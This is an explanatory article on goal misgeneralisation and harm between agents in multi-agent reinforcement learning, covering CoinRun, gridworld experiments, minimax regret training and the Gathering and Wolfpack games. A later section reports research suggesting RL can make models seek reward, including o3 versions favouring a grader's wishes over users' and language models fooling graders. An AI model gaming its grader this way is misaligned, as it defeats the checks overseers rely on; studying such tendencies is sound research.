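# Goal misgeneralisation and harmful competition in multi-agent reinforcement learning and evolved agents

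## Goals, rewards and competing learners

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the reward it collects over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and at least one of them learns from reward. Agents that learn or evolve alongside others often pick up behaviour that nobody wrote into their objective, such as disabling rivals, sending false signals or crashing the opposing program.

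The cause of harmful behaviour is harder to identify than it looks. The designer may have written a bad reward function. The reward function may have been fine, but the agent learned a goal that only resembled the intended one. Or nothing may have gone wrong with either the reward function or the learning, and the agent harmed another agent because doing so increased its own reward.

### How reward and selection shape behaviour

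An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The aim of training is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as the expected value of Σ R(s, a) over the states s and actions a of an episode. In common policy-gradient methods, the network gives each available action a probability. The agent acts and receives rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of actions that were followed by more reward than expected, repeating this process millions of times.

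Reward changes the network during training, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the trained policy will pursue reward itself. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this argument for policy-gradient training. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would have to choose the reward over the pizza. Many agents could score very well without meeting this definition.

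Evolution makes no such adjustment. Programs in a population compete, and the process copies the fitter ones with small random changes. A program's fitness is a score, or simply its success at reproducing. Here too, the programs can end up pursuing something other than what they were selected for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives humans as an example. Evolution selected them for genetic fitness, but they mostly care about things like food and love.

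### Several learners in one environment

The standard formal setting is the stochastic game, which Murphy defines as having a set of agents numbered 1 to n, a set of states, and a rule for choosing the starting state. Each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ and reward function Rᵢ. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s leads to state s′ under the joint action a, which lists every agent's action. Rewards also depend on the joint action, so another agent can lower agent i's reward without changing Rᵢ.

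Suppose agent i treats the others as part of the scenery, which is what the method called independent learning amounts to. The transition rule it faces is then

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i, and the sum runs over all combinations of those actions. The product multiplies the probabilities that the other agents' policies πⱼ assign to them. The rule that agent i is trying to learn therefore depends on the other agents' policies and changes whenever those policies improve.

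An agent's expected reward can change even while its own policy and the environment stay fixed, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out. Suppose two runners share a walkway, and a step forward succeeds unless the neighbour shoves. Early in training the neighbour shoves more or less at random, say one turn in ten, so stepping forward works 90% of the time. Later it shoves four turns in five, and the same step works 20% of the time, although the physics of the walkway have not changed. A learner cannot average this change away like noise. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes it to the structured learning of the other agents, which breaks an assumption behind ordinary single-agent methods.

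A distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. In a multi-agent setting, a change of opponent is enough to cause one.

Self-play, which trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, is a popular way to supply opponents that improve as the agent does. It suits zero-sum games, where one side's gain equals the other side's loss. In chess, a single policy can play both colours if the program swaps the two sides' pieces in the policy's input. Murphy notes that in zero-sum games with no hidden information, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no player gains by changing only its own. In other games, it can cycle through strategies and leave a policy that is easy to beat.

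Exploitability measures how easy. It is how much an opponent can gain by switching to the best available reply to a fixed policy. For a two-player zero-sum game the usual formula averages over both players:

½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

J is player 1's expected reward, and the primes mark the policy a player switches to. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1. If both players always choose rock, either could switch to paper and win every round, so the exploitability is 1. If both choose each move at random with equal probability, it is 0. Exploitability matters a good deal in security work, where researchers train a defender to protect a simulated computer network against an attacker that intrudes on it. Technical papers call the defender blue and the attacker red.

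Many games are not zero-sum. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. In Murphy's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −3 each. But each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

### When a goal generalises wrongly

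Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to see with one agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, and gave it a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour is better described as moving right than as reaching the coin.

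Success rates alone can hide the failure, because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues found that, in this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

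Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. In the new situation, the policy earns low reward, and its path looks more like that of an agent pursuing a goal than that of an aimless mechanism. They formalise the second condition by comparing two probabilities of the observed path τ: p_agt(τ), averaged over agents pursuing various possible rewards, and p_dev(τ), averaged over "devices", which are policies with no goal assumed. The condition holds if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's former location was an agent, compared with 0.0674 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues concede that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally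 into the framework.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that applies more widely. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model was trained with correct feedback but, in a new situation, behaves consistently with some other goal instead of pursuing the intended one, even though it has the capabilities the intended goal requires. The definition doesn't require the model to have an internal desire or representation of a goal. It also covers agents that never stop learning. In an experiment with one such agent, Shah and colleagues counted everything the agent had experienced so far as its training.

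Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation occurs only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and contains a proxy, something that correlates with reward during training but not later. Other agents provide many such proxies, because an agent that has met only one kind of partner or opponent has had no reason to learn which of the other agent's habits matter.

### Telling the causes apart

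A misspecified objective is a reward or fitness measure that scores unwanted behaviour highly. Langosco and colleagues point out that this can be told apart from goal misgeneralisation in practice by the agent's score, because an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on its reward. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is incorrect when the objective is misspecified. When a goal misgeneralises, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together.

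In a capability failure, an agent in a new situation stops acting competently towards any goal. The difference between this and goal misgeneralisation affects how to repair the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. A better model should reduce the agent's blunders, but if the agent has learned to value the wrong thing, the better model may only help it pursue that thing more competently.

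Instrumental harm occurs when an agent gains reward by harming another agent, even though no reward term covers the harm itself. It can happen without any fault in the learning, as when agents gathering scarce apples disable each other to get more of them.

Most cases of harmful behaviour can be classified by asking whether the training feedback scored the behaviour highly, whether the agent stayed competent when the situation changed, and whether the harm raised the agent's own reward. An invented game shows why all three questions are needed.

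Two runners start at one end of a walkway that is just wide enough for them to pass each other. There is a lamp at the far end. A runner can step forward or shove its neighbour off, and a fallen runner needs twenty turns to climb back. Runner A shoves runner B off in each of the three versions of the race below.

In the lead race, the designer wants fast runners but rewards each one for its own distance along the walkway minus its rival's. If runner B falls, B's distance stops growing and runner A's reward climbs. The objective is misspecified because it rewards being far ahead rather than running fast.

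In the barrel race, the designer gives A 1 point for reaching the lamp and deducts 1 for knocking a runner off the walkway. During training, orange barrels sometimes block the walkway and A learns to shove them aside. All the runners it meets are grey. A then meets B, a runner in orange, and shoves B off before reaching the lamp. It scores 0, but would have scored 1 by walking past. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, although A may have mistaken B for a barrel blocking its way. A good check is to put an orange runner behind A, where it blocks nothing. If A turns back to shove it, "clear away orange things" is a fair description of A's goal.

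In the prize race, the first runner to touch the lamp gets a reward of 1, and nothing else is rewarded. Runners A and B are equally fast, so A's expected reward is one half if it leaves B alone. Shoving B delays A by one turn and B by twenty, which raises A's expected reward to nearly 1. The harm to B is instrumental because it helps A get the reward. If both runners were instead rewarded for reaching the lamp, with 0.01 deducted per turn, the same shove would lower A's reward by 0.01 with no benefit to A.

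| Cause of the shove | Did training feedback score it highly? | Did A stay competent after a change? | Did the harm raise A's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective (lead race) | Yes, through a term about the rival | No change needed | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation (barrel race) | No, it carried a penalty | Yes | No |
| Instrumental harm (prize race) | Yes, through winning | No change needed | Yes |

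If A had flailed with the camera upside down and knocked B off by accident, the answer to the middle question would be no, and the case would be a capability failure.

The distinction between the lead race and the prize race is debatable. If nobody wanted shoving, the prize race's objective was also misspecified in a broad sense. But the designer can fix the lead race by deleting the term that refers to the rival, while the prize race has no faulty term to delete, so the designer has to add a penalty or change the rules. If the aim of a game is to knock the opponent over, shoving is good play.

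An early attempt to order the field started from the loser's side. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defined a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. Manheim listed five kinds:

- Accidental steering: agents together push a system somewhere at least one of them did not anticipate. Two pricing programs on Amazon did this when they drove a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
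- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash anyway, for instance by spending on the capture of a resource what they could have spent on using it.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model of the system.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence.
- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the machinery the victim runs on, and can alter its reward, data or output.

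The examples include toy models and incidents from markets and elsewhere. Manheim classified failures by how an agent's model of other agents goes wrong, which does not explain why the aggressor acted. For example, a runner that never expected to be shoved has the same incomplete model of the other runners in all three races.

### Does a simple policy have a goal?

Saying that a policy has a goal may be an overstatement. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) separates two possible meanings of "goal", the objective an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of a system's behaviour and the objective the system actively uses in its computation. A policy could have the first without the second.

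Sceptics hold that we can only measure how well describing a system as a goal-directed agent predicts its behaviour. They can draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises roughly as the view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is such an agent. Some goal will always fit a system's behaviour. For example, a policy that walks into a wall forever perfectly maximises walking into that wall. MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), avoid this trivial result by measuring goals over outcomes and excluding the system's own actions.

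Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think there is a more basic problem, because the same behaviour may fit several goals. A mouse heading for cheese could want that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its path may fit all three. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

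The best evidence on the other side comes from examining activations inside a network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right part of a maze. Eleven of the 128 channels at one layer tracked where the cheese was. By changing one of 32,768 activations, the researchers could often send the agent to a spot they chose. When they replaced the eleven channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) provides similar evidence from an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and forms an internal representation of its future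 states and actions.

This is stronger evidence than the failed classifier. Raw weights are a poor place to look because many different sets of weights can do the same job, whereas Mini and colleagues intervened on a running network. Still, their edits only partly controlled the agent. The same network went for the cheese in some mazes and for the old corner in others, partly depending on how near the cheese was, so it was already a simplification to say the agent had a single goal.

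In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another, and tested them on pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of the two the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although training did not require consistent choices. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that a good fit shows only that the scores describe the agents' behaviour. That is enough for classifying failures, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires nothing more, but a claim about what happens inside an agent needs an intervention like the one on the cheese channels.

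Competition makes it harder even to judge whether a supposed goal fits an agent's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, one of which moves away from it. The other cannot tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell without knowing the first mouse's decision rule, which may depend on its own. An experimenter can remove this circularity by scripting one animal's behaviour and watching the other. Shah and colleagues did something similar when they replaced an agent's reliable partner with one that misled it.

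## Agents that followed the wrong partner or guarded against absent threats

The misled agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* moves around a simulated 3D world containing obstacles and coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random order for the spheres and hides it from the agent. The agent receives a reward for entering the correct next sphere and a penalty for entering a wrong one. Its observations include its past reward, so in principle it can tell straight away when it has gone wrong.

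The Cultural General Intelligence Team built this agent to learn from others. In some training episodes, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order and dropped out at random moments. Copying the expert is much easier than trying orders until one works. The trained agent followed the bot closely, usually got the order right on the first attempt, and continued from memory after the bot had gone. The reward included no term for following, but training included a side task of predicting the bot's position relative to the agent, which presumably helped the agent keep track of it.

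Suppose the order is blue, yellow, purple. While the expert is there, "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" both send the agent to blue, then yellow, then purple, and both earn the full reward. If the expert drops out after a complete round, repeating the same route is still correct. If there is no partner at all, the second rule does not apply and the agent has to search for the order by itself. A policy of following any partner and exploring only when alone therefore fits every training episode. Reward could have favoured one rule over the other only if a partner had sometimes been wrong, because otherwise both rules led to the same actions.

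Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order and never drops out. The trained agent kept following it after the first penalty, when a sensible agent might have tried something else. It steered competently around the obstacles, but its reward fell further below zero, and it did far worse than a random policy.

When Shah and colleagues instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This capability failure hurt its score less than following the wrong partner did, since an agent that stands still or wanders about usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

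The anti-expert case is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, though it is debatable whether the agent could have pursued the intended goal in the new situation, as the definition requires. Shah and colleagues argue that noticing the mistake is straightforward in principle because the agent's observations include the penalties. But an agent whose guides had always been right may never have learned to treat a penalty as evidence against its guide. Their provisional test counts an agent as capable of something if a little extra tuning would produce it, which is a lenient standard. The case also differs from most harm between rival agents because the agent hurt only itself. In Manheim's terms, it was the victim of input spoofing, although the bot that misled it had nothing to gain.

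### Shields after the monsters have gone

In the monster gridworld, the other agents are enemies. The agent can see the whole grid and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Monsters chase the agent, and a collision gives it a reward of -1 unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no reward. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

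Shah and colleagues trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested each on 200-step episodes and averaged the results over 100 episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so for the agent trained only on 25-step episodes, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters" worked about equally well.

Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after that point. The 25-step agent then kept collecting shields, and over the long episodes it gathered more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agent. The 100-step agent behaved almost identically to the 200-step one. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random, which is about what one would expect if they were no longer seeking shields.

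The 25-step agent failed only partially, since it did eat apples and its behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and pure shield-hoarding. It had received reward for apples and never for a shield, so it had the evidence to tell the two goals apart. But a policy that ignored this evidence lost very little reward in 25 steps.

Any agent that trains under constant attack is in a similar position, because training rewards it for defending itself well but never penalises it for defending itself when there is no attacker. Testing under the same conditions won't reveal the problem, and the shield collector would have passed a 25-step test. The better the agent fights, the sooner it reaches the part of the episode where no attackers remain, which it has no experience of.

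How much this matters depends on how much the unnecessary defence wastes. Collecting a spare shield takes only a few steps. Network defenders that overuse actions with large drawbacks may have the same problem, with more serious consequences, although their rewards may be the cause. The experiment does not suggest that an agent that has learned to defend itself will attack bystanders, since the unnecessary defence consisted of picking things up.

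The tree gridworld contains no other agent, but here too the agent changes its own situation. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets. At first it chops so poorly that about 10 trees are usually standing, and getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Once it is good enough to cut down the last few, it removes every tree in most copies of the world. Its reward then stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover, because none grew back.

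They count this as goal misgeneralisation because all the agent's experience up to its first peak fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". This is the least convincing of the three cases, because an agent that has never seen scarcity might just as well not know how trees grow back, and better knowledge would then fix the problem.

Shah and colleagues designed both gridworlds to produce the failure, but the sphere-follower was an existing agent that turned out to have it. They acknowledge that examples designed for this purpose reveal little about how often goals misgeneralise in practice.

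### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The longer episodes fixed the shield collector by adding variety. The Cultural General Intelligence Team proposed fixing the sphere-follower in the same way, by training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to follow selectively. Both remedies require someone to think of the right kind of variety in advance. Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a human whenever their outputs differ, but an agent that waits for all the outputs to match may hardly ever act.

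Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, hand the search for variety to an adversary. They call each possible set-up of the environment a level, θ. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the return the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted, and the maximum is taken over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training minimises regret on levels that an adversary picks to make it as large as possible.

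The monster game shows the difference, with invented returns on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Level with monsters | Level without monsters |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Return from collecting shields only when needed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Return from always collecting shields | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Regret from always collecting shields | 0 | 0.7 |

If 1% of training levels have no monsters, the sensible policy averages 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.901 and the hoarder averages 0.894. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either policy. An adversary that chooses levels to maximise regret would give the hoarder only monster-free levels, where it scores 0.7 below the best possible, so the hoarder would have to change. The sensible policy has no regret on any level, so the adversary could not exploit it.

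Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing those with the lowest return. Suppose one more level had so many monsters that no policy could score above 0.2, and both policies scored 0.2 there. An adversary that minimises return would always choose that level for both policies, because even the hoarder gets 0.3 in an empty level. The hoarder would then get no training that could correct its mistake. An adversary that maximises regret would not choose the hopeless level, because the hoarder's regret there is zero.

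Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems along these lines. In one, α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than some amount C, and β is the share of such levels after deployment. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and training guarantees only an average return within ε of the best, then whenever α ≤ ε, some policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC on average after deployment. The policy can lose at most 1 in each of the rare training levels where the proxy does badly, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not how likely that is.

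Their second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return under every deployment mix of the same levels. If the policy can see which level it is in, it could in principle play each level perfectly, so the optimum is zero regret. A policy within ε of that optimum loses at most ε in any level, and therefore in any mixture of them.

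In practice the guarantee holds only roughly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated grid worlds, some by sampling levels from a fixed distribution and others by methods that keep adjusting the levels to raise the agent's regret. Agents trained on the fixed distribution misgeneralised. Those trained with the regret-based methods did so less, especially under the more advanced methods, but they did not always learn a minimax regret policy and sometimes still pursued the proxy. One likely reason is that the best achievable return is unknown in most levels, so the methods must estimate regret.

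The guarantee also requires that the adversary can build the revealing levels and that the reward is reliable in them. The first condition is hard to meet when other agents are present, because the mathematics has only one learner and must treat any partner or rival as part of the level. If the adversary in the sphere game could choose the partner's route, it should soon produce an anti-expert, because following one leads to high regret. It would never find the fault if it could choose only expert partners. The theorem also doesn't cover a human opponent whose strategy was not among the adversary's options. For cases where the policy cannot see everything about the level, such as when the order of the spheres is hidden, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version that allows for the regret no single policy could avoid.

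### Goals that outlast the task that taught them

Adding the missing situations later may not work as well as including them from the start. Brown and Young trained their maze agents on each goal for 3 million steps, with a new 8 × 8 maze every episode. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

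Agents kept some first-stage preferences, including ones for shapes and colours that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer it more strongly, and their preference for the new feature grew less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that learns to reach a red cross and then a black cross should come to favour crosses more strongly and develop little preference for black. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. Agents also learned some features more easily than others. Shape generally influenced them more than colour, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest.

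To explain this, Brown and Young represent an agent by a few hidden variables and simulate how reward changes them during training. With data from 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze, their model predicted preferences accurately and generalised to kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

This suggests that a shield collector trained first under constant attack and then in peace could keep some of its old habit. That is an extrapolation, since the mazes had no enemies, and there is reason to expect the two cases to differ. In the maze stages without distractors, an agent in its second stage never met its old goal, so keeping the old preference did not reduce its reward. In a peaceful stage with shields present, every detour to collect one would reduce the agent's reward. The 100-step agent experienced both attack and peace within the same episodes,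 which was enough to prevent the habit.

### What varied training favours

Varied training seems useful, though it is hard to get enough variety, but it may also encourage models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the amount of computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

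Suppose a developer can run only 100,000 practice episodes. Dividing them equally among 10 games gives each game 10,000 episodes, but dividing them among 1,000 games gives each only 100. A trick that works in one game can improve only during that game's episodes, while a strategy such as "work out what the scorer rewards and do that" can improve during all 100,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier and much simpler model of the same process, sorts each attempt at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The agent has a separate skill level for each approach. That skill improves faster the more the agent uses the approach, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts out more effective or improves quickly enough. Adding environments favours this reasoning further if the skill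 transfers well. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments are needed before it becomes dominant.

The model assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve the approach that reasons about reward, an assumption its author calls probably unrealistic. A commenter on the essay made the more basic objection that arithmetic also works across environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied environments could therefore favour ordinary competence just as well as reward-seeking.

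Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that others, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it hardly refutes the o3 result, but it is some evidence that the effect isn't automatic. Both tests compared models with more and less reinforcement learning, so neither isolates the effect of variety.

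The prediction is consistent with the results on minimax regret because the two concern different alternatives to the intended goal. Hoarding shields is a narrow proxy that fails as soon as the monsters disappear, so a varied set of levels will expose it. An agent that seeks reward itself collects shields when there are monsters and apples when there are none, as its designers want. Its regret is zero in every level where the reward is correct, so the adversary cannot use those levels to distinguish it from an agent that has learned the intended goal. The two agents would behave differently only where the reward is wrong or the agent can tamper with it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward. Training on varied levels can therefore remove narrow proxies while favouring the very broad proxy of seeking reward.

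Brown and Young's agents saw only a picture of a maze and trained on one or two goals, so they had little opportunity to learn anything as general as reward-seeking. Their old preference for crosses persisted, but this doesn't show whether training on a thousand mixed tasks would produce reward-seeking.

The sphere-follower is a more interesting case for this argument because it could observe its own reward throughout and still followed its partner into one penalty after another. A reward-seeker would have dropped the anti-expert and scored better. Training the agent with unreliable partners would work by making it pay attention to its score, which in that game accurately counts correct visits. The same attention would be less welcome in a language model that can fool its grader. A direct test would hold the total amount of training fixed, vary the number of partners or tasks, and then put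 the agents in a situation where the score is wrong.

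## Agents that disable each other when food is scarce

A game called Gathering closely resembles the prize race, in which one runner shoves another to reach the lamp first. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) rewarded two agents for eating apples and gave each a beam that could temporarily remove the other from the game. Firing the beam earned no reward, but the agents learned to fire it at each other when apples were scarce.

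Gathering is a two-player game played on a grid in episodes of 1,000 steps. On each step a player can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam in a straight line. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. A player hit twice disappears for a set time and then returns. Neither player gains or loses reward when this happens, so the only possible reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Rewards also don't depend on how the two players' scores compare, whereas selection on relative success can favour harming a rival even when food is plentiful.

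### When a shot pays

A simplified, invented version of the game shows why scarcity matters. Suppose each agent can eat at most 1 apple a step, apples appear at a rate of 1 a step, and the agents split them equally. Aiming and firing takes 5 steps, during which the shooter eats nothing, and removes the rival for 25 steps. The shooter gives up half an apple a step while it aims, then eats an extra half an apple a step while it is alone:

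25 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 10 apples

If 2 apples appear per step, both agents are already eating as fast as they can. An agent gains nothing by removing its rival, and it misses 5 apples during the 5 steps it spends aiming. At a supply of about 1.67 apples per step, the apples it gains by removing the rival equal the apples it misses while aiming.

Whether firing is worthwhile also depends on how long the rival is removed. With 1 apple a step, a shot that removes the rival for less than 5 steps loses more apples than it gains. A longer removal also isn't worthwhile if the agent cares little about the future, because the loss comes before the gain. An agent that discounts apples by 20% per step of delay would value the loss at about 1.7 apples and the later gain at about 0.8, so it shouldn't fire. At a discount of 1% per step, the default in Gathering, the shot would still be worth about 8 apples.

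### What the agents learned

Each agent in Gathering learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. Training repeatedly adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor (0.99 by default) and η sets the size of the adjustment. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Firing gives r = 0, so the agent can learn to value a shot only for the rewards that follow it. Over many updates, the estimated value of a shot that removes the rival comes to include the apples the agent then eats alone.

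Both agents learned independently, so neither modelled how the other learned. At the start of training, all their actions were random, so each fired on about one step in eight. The share of random actions then fell to 10%.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps. They measured "aggressiveness" as the number of beam actions divided by the time both players were in the game. Agents fired the beam often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted. When beam use changed during training, it almost always rose.

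The agents' design also affected how often they fired. Agents that discounted the future less fired more, as the calculation above would suggest, except when apples grew back faster than one agent could eat them. Agents with larger networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hitting a moving rival, whereas an agent can collect apples almost without regard to what its rival does. Agents that stored more past experience for training fired less, which the researchers attribute to the extra experience improving dodging more than aiming.

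The measure counts shots rather than successful removals, so an agent that keeps missing could appear more aggressive than one that removes its rival with two shots.

### Defining a sequential social dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent makes a single choice to cooperate or defect, but in Gathering it has to learn a whole policy to do either, and may learn it badly. Leibo and colleagues call games like Gathering sequential social dilemmas, and define them by the payoffs that cooperative and defecting policies get against each other.

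To estimate the payoffs, they took agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then made the agents play one another and averaged the scores. R is the payoff to each player when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs satisfy four conditions:

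1. R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
4. T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

We can put numbers on these conditions in the invented apple game by counting the apples each agent eats over 30 steps. We assume that if only one agent fires, its target keeps eating its usual share until it disappears. If both fire, we assume that neither eats for 5 steps and each has an even chance of removing the other.

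| Average apples over 30 steps | Supply of 1 a step | Supply of 2 a step |
|---|---|---|
| R: neither fires | 15 | 30 |
| T: only this agent fires | 25 | 25 |
| S: only the rival fires | 2.5 | 5 |
| P: both fire | 12.5 | 12.5 |

With 1 apple a step, all the conditions hold, and both greed and fear favour firing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With 2 apples a step, greed no longer favours firing, because an agent earns 25 by firing at a peaceful rival but 30 if both stay peaceful. Fear still does, because an agent whose rival fires earns 12.5 by firing too and only 5 by staying peaceful. Plentiful food therefore makes peace stable only if each agent expects the other to be peaceful, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt.

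In the Gathering experiments, most settings that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. When both agents fired, they tended to take turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fired got none.

### Wolfpack and the effect of larger networks

In Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are within it. The idea is that a lone wolf might lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the capture radius was wider. Some found each other first and then hunted together. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

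Larger networks made the wolves cooperate more, but made agents in Gathering cooperate less. Both results arise because a larger network makes the harder strategy easier to learn, whether or not that strategy is cooperative. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder because it takes coordination, while a wolf hunting alone can ignore its partner. In Gathering, aggression is harder to learn than peaceful behaviour.

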